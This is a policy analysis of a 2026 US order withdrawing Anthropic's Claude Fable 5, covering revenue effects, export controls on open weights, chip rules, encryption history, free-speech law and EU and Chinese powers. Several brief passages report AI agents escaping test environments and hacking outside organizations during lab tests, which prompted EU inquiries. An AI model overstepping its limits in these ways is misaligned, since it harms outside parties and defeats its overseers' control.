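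Fable 5 was also a small part of Anthropic's business, accounting for 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent. Kharazian thinks businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. But these figures come from after the shutdown, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter filter and new limits on use, which may have put some customers off.

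Ramp's data has gaps too. It shows how many businesses pay for a service, but not how much of their work they have moved to it. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers may not appear in the data. Most importantly, the data covers American businesses, while the objection is strongest for foreign ones, which have more reason to fear an American export control.

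### Anthropic's sales and share price

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It reached about $47 billion in May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and more than $65 billion in July. By these figures, it grew by about $7.6 billion a month before the order and about $9 billion a month across the period that included it. The percentage growth rate fell by more than half, but that often happens as a company gets bigger. The figures are unaudited and project a full year's revenue from a short recent period.

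One possible sign that the order may have driven customers away is that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which began the day Fable 5 returned. Mowshowitz (2026) notes the slowdown in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus. But OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, Kimi K3 came out the following week, and Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon. The Department of War said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The totals don't show how much of the slowdown came from each cause.

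Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes toward it could reduce its revenue, disrupt its business and damage its reputation. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) links the warning to both the restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the Pentagon dispute. But companies list almost anything that might go wrong in a prospectus, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) calls such policy warnings routine. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Anthropic also lists human extinction as a risk. None of Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from the prospectus is about the June order.

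Investors were worried at first. The day after the order, Fortune (2026) suggested that it could make them less eager to buy shares in Anthropic, which a recent funding round had valued at $965 billion. The forecaster FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public before late May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and that this disclosure might lengthen the regulators' review.

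Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, about six months before that date. Its first-day closing price valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Any lasting financial damage from the order was clearly small enough for investors to overlook.

The valuation doesn't prove much beyond that. Investors were buying a claim on many years of profits during a boom in AI shares, and we don't know what they would have paid if the order had never happened. They may also have decided that another order was unlikely, or that it would end as quickly as the first. That judgment about the government's behavior might change after a second shutdown.

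The claim about revenue is therefore unsupported so far, and the claim about American influence is mostly untested. Gordon notes that Chinese open-weight models are popular in many developing countries but were already popular there before June. Influence also changes slowly. A government or a large foreign company may take a year or more to choose a new supplier, and by then it will be hard to know whether it switched because of the order, the price or something else.

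Anthropic could test part of the objection with its own records by comparing customers who used Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12 with similar customers who didn't. If the Fable 5 users later spent less on Claude or left more often, especially those outside the United States, that would be direct evidence for the objection, which currently has none.

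## Can a state withdraw a model whose weights are public?

A state cannot withdraw a model with public weights in the way the US government withdrew Claude Fable 5. Once people have downloaded the weights, no company can switch off their copies. A government can still make the model harder to rent, illegal to buy or more expensive to run, which would affect most businesses that use it. It can do much less about a criminal gang or an intelligence service with its own copy.

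Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where many users depend on a few suppliers that a government can regulate. The developer's own servers are the chokepoint for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model the government has to look for one among hosting companies, chip suppliers, and developers that haven't yet published their weights.

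### Export law mostly ignores published weights

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) don't apply to unclassified software or technology that its owner has published. Section 734.7(a) treats something as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. If an American lab posts a model's weights this way, a programmer in Moscow can download them without an export license.

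Even the one American rule that put model weights on the control list, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), excluded published weights and covered only certain advanced "closed-weight" models. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a covered model also had to have been trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations. The law firm added that an open-weight model's exclusion would depend on its license terms. A developer that lets anyone download a model but limits who can pass it on may not have "published" it in the legal sense.

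Oddly, the rule meant that a company that kept its weights private might need a license to send them to one customer in India, while a company that published its weights needed none. There was some logic to this, since a license can't keep a file from people who already have it.

The Bureau could narrow the exclusion for future models, as it already does for some encryption software, which can remain under the EAR even after publication. But according to an essay in Just Security, controls on open models would force developers to check who was downloading them, "destroying the core of open access", and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

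### Where a government can still act

| Measure | Whom it reaches | How people can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid companies to host the model | Businesses and developers that rent it over the internet | Rent it from a host abroad, or download it and run it themselves |
| Bar people from buying or using it | Public agencies, contractors and large firms that check their software for legal problems | Use a retrained copy under another name, or use it privately |
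| Restrict chips and cloud computing | Anyone who needs a lot of computing power, mainly developers of new models | Smuggle chips, rent through a front company, or buy chips made elsewhere |
| Require approval before publication | Developers in that country | Publish from another country, or leak the weights |

Restricting hosts is probably the most useful of these once a model's weights are public. Most businesses would rather rent a model than buy the hardware to run it, and a host can watch for abuse and close accounts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers abandon export controls that don't work and focus more on the firms that provide access to models.

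Such an order would have a very uneven effect, though. A hospital group that rents a Chinese model from an American host would lose it the same day, while a ransomware gang that had already downloaded the weights could keep using it. Some of the host's other customers would start running their own copies, and the host could no longer see what they were doing.

A ban on use has a similar weakness, because an inspector can't easily tell which model is inside a product. A company can download a banned model, train it further on its own data and give it a new name. Large firms would mostly obey because they have lawyers and a lot to lose, so a ban would reduce ordinary use more than dangerous use.

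### The November 2026 chip rule

The US government has worked on chips more than on any other chokepoint. It already required licenses to send the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in a data center in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, is meant to close that gap.

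Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The requirement also applies if a data center starts serving such customers later. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get a license. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion unusually high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so shipping the chips there now also requires a license, with an exception for American companies.

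The interim final rule on remote GPU access controls computing power, not models. It formally rescinded the 2025 rule and removed the export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department took model weights off its public control list five months after it required a license for foreigners just to use Claude.

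The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rates about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

- Training a frontier model takes thousands of such chips for weeks or months, which is far above the threshold.
- Running a finished model takes far fewer. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and rate about 253,000 units, or 2% of the threshold.

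A data center could therefore rent sixteen chips to each of 47 Chinese companies and stay within the limit. The rule may slow the training of the next Chinese model and could make it harder to serve millions of users from rented American chips, but it can't withdraw a model that is already public.

Chip controls may not stop the next model from being built. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to Stan (2026) in *White House*, a White House official said in July that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this. If the official was right, chip controls failed to stop the Chinese model that worried Washington most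 this summer.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It cites better algorithms, weak enforcement and a grey market growing faster than the agencies trying to contain it. It recommends several layers of control instead, including limits on access to running models. Chinese developers also need American chips less than they used to. aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes a competitive open-weight model trained without any Nvidia hardware.

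The House-passed bill on remote access would regulate cloud services more directly. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says that the bill, depending on its final scope, could also let the Bureau control access to American models. That would give the government a firmer basis for orders like the one in June, but no new power over weights that people have already downloaded.

### The last time: encryption

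The United States has tried before to control software that anyone could copy. Strong encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and until the 1990s the government treated it as a weapon of war. Exporters needed a license from the State Department, and from the end of 1996 most needed one from the Commerce Department instead.

For years, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez decrypted a message from the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using computers at his institute and elsewhere. American customers could get a version with 128-bit keys, which nobody could have broken by trying every key.

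Strong encryption spread anyway. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon turned up abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's code as a printed book, which the rules didn't restrict. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

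Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it with other researchers. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he challenged the rules in court in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled the next year that source code is speech under the First Amendment.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that the license requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a final decision, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court. The panel stressed that its holding was narrow. It covered source code that cryptographers use to express ideas, and did not establish that all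 software is speech.

The *Bernstein* ruling isn't a binding precedent, though people often cite it as if it had settled the matter. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place, and a judge eventually dismissed the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't strike down the export rules.

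The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. A 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreigners who couldn't buy American encryption had many alternatives. Software companies complained that they were losing sales, and many members of Congress supported them. Online shopping also needed strong encryption to be safe. It is hard to say which reason mattered most.

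The controls probably delayed strong encryption in everyday products for several years, which would have helped American spies. But they left security problems that outlasted them. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

### Why AI may be easier to control

Encryption programs run on any computer and are so small that activists in the 1990s printed a working one on T-shirts. A frontier model, by contrast, may need a terabyte of storage and a rack of expensive chips. These requirements keep casual users from running the largest models at home, but they aren't much of an obstacle to organized criminals, who can rent the chips. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, sixteen chips cost $48 an hour.

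Models differ from encryption much more in what it takes to create them. One good mathematician can design a new cipher, but training a frontier model takes far more computing power than a laptop has. A government that can limit large purchases of chips therefore has some influence over who builds the next powerful model, which it never had over who wrote the next encryption program.

The government also has a stronger reason to control AI models than encryption. A model can help someone break into a computer, whereas encryption mainly protects its users, although it can hide crimes.

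An open-weight model may be outdated within a year, whereas a well-designed cipher from the 1990s can still protect a message today. A delay of a few months is therefore more useful for AI than for encryption if defenders use the time to fix the flaws that the model could have found. Delay helps less against biological weapons, because people can't fix the body's vulnerabilities the way they fix software.

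### Are model weights speech?

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether a state can withdraw a model whose weights are public, but argues that even so, the government should build First Amendment protections into any system for licensing weights.

*Bernstein* gives limited help to someone who wants to publish weights. Programmers can read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but nobody can understand an argument by reading the trillion numbers in a model's weights. Researchers do, however, study published weights to learn how models work, and a developer's decisions about how a model should answer questions are partly decisions about the content of its answers.

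The government could regulate weights even if they are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. The government could make a similar argument about a model that helps people attack power grids. A rule that favored models with particular political views would be much harder to defend.

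Vagle's advice makes sense because, without the safeguards, officials could lose the whole licensing system if courts decide that weights are speech, perhaps in the middle of an emergency. If courts instead decide that weights aren't speech, officials who added the safeguards will only have gone through some unnecessary procedure.

The Supreme Court set out the basic safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove there that the film is unprotected. The June order had no such safeguards. The free-speech claim against that order was weaker because Fable 5 was a hosted model, but officials who sent a similar letter to stop a developer from publishing weights would face the prior-restraint objection directly.

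### Should the United States restrict Chinese models?

The question became urgent in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026) cites an Axios report that parts of the Trump administration had already tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models and that K3 had revived the effort. Zhang writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in making Washington look anxious, but other sources describe a similar push. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested they were about to restrict Chinese models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

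Export controls are poorly suited to withdrawing a Chinese model because they restrict what leaves the United States, not what enters it. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A listing mainly restricts what people can send to a company, so it wouldn't stop an American from downloading DeepSeek's models.

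The Commerce Department has a separate power over foreign technology that threatens American security. It used that power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian firm Kaspersky. The ban worked partly because it also cut off updates, without which antivirus software soon becomes useless. A downloaded AI model keeps working without updates.

On July 24, American technology companies responded to the talk of restrictions with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft organized it, and Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that it had 235 signatories by August 2. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, and that Anthropic didn't.

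The signatories said open models were key to keeping America's technological lead, according to Fortune (2026). In their letter on Microsoft's website, they accepted that unlawful copying from closed models is a real problem, but wanted "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for it. They also wrote that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", because such models can be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

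That last point is fair, and the escapes from test environments this summer support it. But it doesn't show that open models are safer, since nobody can recall them. The signatories' commercial interests matter too. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft rents them computers. Anthropic competes with open models and has no such business, so its absence isn't very surprising either.

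The letter's critics don't all want a ban. Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a "terrible idea" but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as developers of closed models should. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) similarly calls for mandatory safety testing of every model, wherever it comes from. This seems better than a ban based on nationality, because an American model can be just as dangerous as a Chinese one. But mandatory testing would be hard to enforce abroad. American developers would have to test a model before publishing it, while Moonshot could publish an untested one from Beijing. The US government could then keep that model off American hosting services, but it couldn't stop Americans from storing copies on their own computers.

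If American developers were stopped from publishing open models, many organizations would probably use Chinese ones instead. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to build frontier models and will adapt open ones, according to an essay by Schiffer in Just Security. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Chan and O'Brien that "the open frontier is becoming increasingly Chinese-built."

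### A power over the most supervised companies

A power to withdraw only hosted models falls on the companies that are easiest to supervise. Anthropic could monitor Fable 5's users, add a new filter within weeks and switch the model off in an evening. Moonshot can do none of this for copies of K3 on other people's computers. If Washington can punish only companies that host their models, it gives developers a reason to publish their weights and customers a reason to prefer models that nobody controls. The incentive for developers is probably weak for now, because companies like Anthropic and OpenAI would lose most of their revenue if they gave their best models away. The usage data suggest that the June order also had little effect on customers.

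The power can still be worth having while the strongest models are hosted. According to aicentral, the research group Epoch AI estimated in June that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and that the gap had held steady through the first half of 2026. If a closed model gains a dangerous new ability, withdrawing it could keep that ability from most attackers until an open model catches up, and give defenders time to prepare.

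The four-month gap is an average for general ability, and the gap for hacking could be longer or shorter. Kimi K3 came out only about five weeks after Fable 5. Axios described Kimi K3 as just about as good as American technology, although Arena's Anastasios Angelopoulos told Chan and O'Brien that Chinese models still lagged overall.

The benefit also shrinks the longer a model stays on sale. If the gap really is four months, a government can gain almost all of that time by withdrawing a model three days after its release, but only about a month if it first spends three months gathering evidence.

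## What powers do other governments have, and how did they react?

The European Union and China can each take an AI model off their own markets, and privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea have already restricted chatbots in theirs. But none of them could have made Claude Fable 5 unavailable worldwide, as the US Commerce Department did with the June order. America's allies complained about losing access, though they had made most of their plans to depend less on American AI before the order.

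### The European route

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must document their models and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, keep them secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026.

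Under Article 93, the Commission's strongest measure is to "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall its model. The request is in practice an order, because under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that doesn't comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A typical case would go roughly like this:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents and information. The European Commission's *Article 91* says the request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline.
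2. If the answers aren't good enough, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions a warning from the Act's scientific panel as a typical reason.
3. The AI Office can discuss the problem with the company in a "structured dialogue". If the company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.
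4. Otherwise, the Commission can request a measure, which could be anything from a better safeguard to withdrawal.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the evaluation procedure. Evaluators can be given access to the model's weights and everything the company's employees can see. The European Commission can also make the company turn off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

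But the Commission can skip most of these steps, and Article 93 doesn't require an evaluation before a withdrawal. The main protection against a hasty withdrawal is the EU's general principle of proportionality, which would let a company argue that a stricter filter would have been enough.

### What the company can do about it

*Article 94*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives model developers the same procedural rights that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gives makers of other products. The Commission must state the "exact grounds" for a measure, tell the company how to challenge it, and normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts.

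If the Commission had already had this power in June and had told Anthropic on Friday, June 12, that it planned to withdraw Fable 5, the 10 days would have run from Monday to June 26, the day Lutnick let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic would have had two weeks to argue its case and work on a new filter, but any criminals using the model to attack hospitals could have kept using it during that time.

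In urgent cases, the Commission can act first, hear the company as soon as possible afterward, and promptly review its decision. The 2026 regulation also lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This power is the closest European equivalent of the June order.

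The Commission can use the emergency power only after a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the company appears to have broken the Act. A company that has followed every rule could therefore keep selling a dangerous model until the Commission used its ordinary powers. The emergency power may also be open to challenge in court, because the Commission based the regulation on two articles that required it to write detailed procedures for evaluations and fines, and neither mentions emergency bans.

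Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* says the Court of Justice of the European Union can review every Commission decision under the Act. In that court, a company would have a much better chance to contest the evidence than Anthropic had under US export law. But suing doesn't automatically suspend a decision. The company would have to request a suspension separately, and a wrongly withdrawn model could stay off the market for months.

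Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The maximum depends on sales in the previous financial year, so it rises quickly for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. Its actual sales that year were probably lower, so a fine in 2026 couldn't have been much more than $270 million. A fine in 2027 could be several times larger. Article 101 doesn't provide for prison, whereas Lutnick's letter threatened criminal penalties.

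### The first European investigations

On August 26, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The requests covered safety, security and how the companies trained their models.

Euronews reported in October 2026 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organizations during tests (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

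Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on December 6. Nobody has reported that the Commission plans to withdraw a model.

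The companies' best defense is probably the Act's exemption for research. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024) quotes Article 2(6), which excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Under Recital 97, the rules also shouldn't cover models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Some lawyers think this means the Act doesn't apply to the incidents, since they happened during testing.

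People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This argument seems strongest for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because the recital only mentions use before a model reaches the market. It also has some force for a model sold later, because the developer has to assess that model's risks, and a breakout during testing is evidence of how well it did so. The exemption looks much stronger for a model that was never released.

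The AI Office may also struggle to do this work quickly. According to an Agence Europe headline, 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. Those 40 have to supervise companies that employ thousands.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is a respected testing body, but it has no comparable power and can't order a company to act on what it finds. Euronews (2026) reported in July that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading labs had preferred to have the institute evaluate their models because it isn't a regulator. It may learn more from companies than the Commission does, because they cooperate with it more willingly.

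### China checks before launch

Chinese regulators rely mainly on approval before release. Rules that took effect in August 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to complete a safety assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to most chatbots.

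The company tests its model first. A national standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and privacy violations. The model should give acceptable answers at least 90% of the time and refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it isn't supposed to answer. The regulator's provincial office reviews the application and passes it to the national office, which publishes a list of registered services but not its reasons for not registering others.

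After launch, companies must also ensure that their services uphold "core socialist values", and if they discover illegal output, they must stop it, fix the model and report the problem. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn the company and set a deadline for improvement. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the violation is serious.

The Chinese government has less need for sudden withdrawals because it can stop an unwanted chatbot before anyone depends on it. It also has hardly any American chatbots to withdraw since, as Gordon notes, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

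These rules cover public services inside China, so they don't prevent a developer from posting weights for foreigners to download. To stop that, Beijing would have to use its export controls. Its list of technologies that require an export license has included some AI since 2020, such as algorithms that recommend content to users. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, complied with the export rules.

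In July, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both the United States and China as tightening control over frontier models. Governments increasingly wanted a say in when such models are released, who can use them and which abilities to restrict. But Beijing did not keep China's leading models at home. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month, and Chinese open-weight models were still gaining users abroad in November.

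### Earlier withdrawals in Italy and South Korea

Privacy regulators restricted chatbots years before the June order. They could do so because chatbots collect what people type, and developers train them on text that contains personal information.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator said OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and didn't check users' ages. A recent bug had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. ChatGPT can't work without processing what users type, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

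Two weeks later, the Garante published a list of conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI restored it on April 28, about four weeks after the block, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. They also found that more people used tools that hide their location, which make a national block on a hosted model easy to get around.

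The Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on January 30, 2025, after asking the company what data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores. The order had no end date, and by the end of 2025 the Garante had not announced that it had lifted it.

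South Korea's privacy commission took a gentler approach, recommending that DeepSeek suspend new downloads while it fixed its privacy practices. The company did so on February 15, 2025. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website still worked. The commission later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without proper consent. Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days, once DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy.

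In the two cases that ended, the regulator said what was wrong and the company fixed enough of it to return. The orders concerned data handling, which a company can change fairly quickly, rather than the model's capabilities. Neither DeepSeek case affected the weights the company had already published, so an Italian firm could still run the model on its own computers.

### Three routes compared

The table compares the June order with the main EU and Chinese powers over AI services.

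| | United States (June order) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law, through a private letter | AI Act, Article 93; the 2026 regulation in emergencies | 2023 rules on generative AI, with other internet and data laws |
| Trigger | "Unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use; a disputed claim to control emerging technology | "Necessary and appropriate"; in emergencies, an urgent risk and an apparent violation | Failure to register, or a breach of content or security rules |
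| Notice | A phone call the same afternoon | At least 10 working days, unless urgent | Often a deadline to correct the problem; none needed in serious cases |
| Reasons published | No, and the company received few | The company gets the exact grounds; Article 93 doesn't require publication | Not for services that fail to get registered |
| Appeal | Mostly limited to constitutional claims and plain excess of authority | Court of Justice | Administrative review and Chinese courts, which are not independent of the Communist Party |
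| Territorial reach | Worldwide | The EU market | Public services in mainland China; export controls are separate |

The European route gives companies the best protections on paper, but the Commission hasn't used it yet, and those protections may prove weaker when officials have to make an urgent decision. Article 93's vague trigger is a weakness, and in its first case the Commission would have to show that it could explain a withdrawal in terms a court could check.

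### Why an importer's order stops at its border

A home government can threaten the company itself. Anthropic's headquarters are in San Francisco, so US officials could prosecute it for serving a customer in Toronto or Tokyo. American export law also covers US-origin technology after it leaves the country.

A country that imports a model can usually punish the company only for what it does in that country's market. The AI Act reflects this limit. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available as supplying it "on the Union market". If the Commission withdrew Fable 5, Anthropic could block connections and billing addresses from the EU's 27 member states and keep offering the model everywhere else, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT when Italy blocked it.

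The company would also find such an order easier to follow than the June order, because website operators can usually determine roughly where a user is but not which passport the user holds.

Governments of importing countries sometimes change products worldwide. If the European Commission demanded a better filter, Anthropic might install it for all users to avoid maintaining two versions. But no company would give up its American sales just because it had lost its European ones.

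A company can also leave a foreign market whose rules it dislikes. It can't easily leave its home country, and moving its headquarters wouldn't help much if the home government still controlled exports of the technology it had developed there. Chinese companies are in the same position. The Chinese government could order DeepSeek to shut down its hosted service everywhere, while the US or the EU could only block the service in its own market.

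### What allies said in June

Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries had obtained access to Mythos through Anthropic's security program. CEPA points out that these institutions had no warning or transition period and no meaningful way to contest the decision. No European or Japanese law could have made Anthropic keep serving them in breach of an American order.

Some politicians reacted angrily. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and presidential candidate, said a country that relied on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns said British hospitals had been piloting the model before a foreign government switched it off. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so Carns may have meant Mythos or exaggerated slightly. Bracy quotes both men in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

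Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on June 14 that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but he thought it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). The next day the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that Europe was "not a security risk" (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026).

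The leaders of the G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, were meeting in Evian, France, that week. President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that US officials recognized the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reported. He warned that American AI companies might lose value if they could switch off access like a light. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more diplomatic, praising American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and arguing that both sides would benefit if Europeans could use them.

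Allies mostly wanted to regain access to the models. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI at a lunch that produced no binding outcome (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Either plan would have left the US government with most of the control.

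The leaders did ask financial and cybersecurity officials to study the risks of frontier models. They also agreed to share data and work toward "common standards" for assessing AI (quoted in Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). Neither commitment required the United States to consult its allies before withdrawing another model.

The scheme didn't restore their access that month. Lutnick's June 26 list included only American institutions, and he lifted the order four days later after talks with Anthropic. European pressure may have helped, but it doesn't appear in published accounts of those talks.

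### What they did about their dependence

Several of the European and Canadian AI plans from the summer were not responses to the shutdown, as their dates show.

| Measure | Timing | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| EU technological sovereignty package | Early June, before the order | Proposed laws to support European chips, cloud computing and AI |
| Canada's AI strategy | Early June, before the order | A national strategy, with a plan for alliances among like-minded countries |
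| More money for French AI companies | June 17, after the order | A promise by Macron |
| EU action plan on AI and cybersecurity | By early July, after the order | Guidance on getting access to advanced models, and a secure testing platform |
| AI Office report on frontier AI | July 15, after the order | Advice from more than 100 experts, whose forum first met in April |

The EU's action plan is probably the most concrete of the later measures, and it is partly about using foreign models more effectively. The European Commission says the guidance will help European organizations in "gaining access to advanced AI models". According to the text on the Council of the EU's website, companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities. The plan was also a response to the hacking abilities of models like Mythos, which had worried European officials since April.

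Bitter says G7 members are directing hundreds of billions of dollars toward technological independence. Much of this spending can't be a reaction to the June order. He cites InvestAI, which the EU announced in February 2025, and French and British programs mainly for quantum computing. South Korea's state-backed competition to develop its own language models also started in 2025. The order may make governments more willing to keep paying for such programs, but any such effect would appear in future budgets rather than in announcements from the same month.

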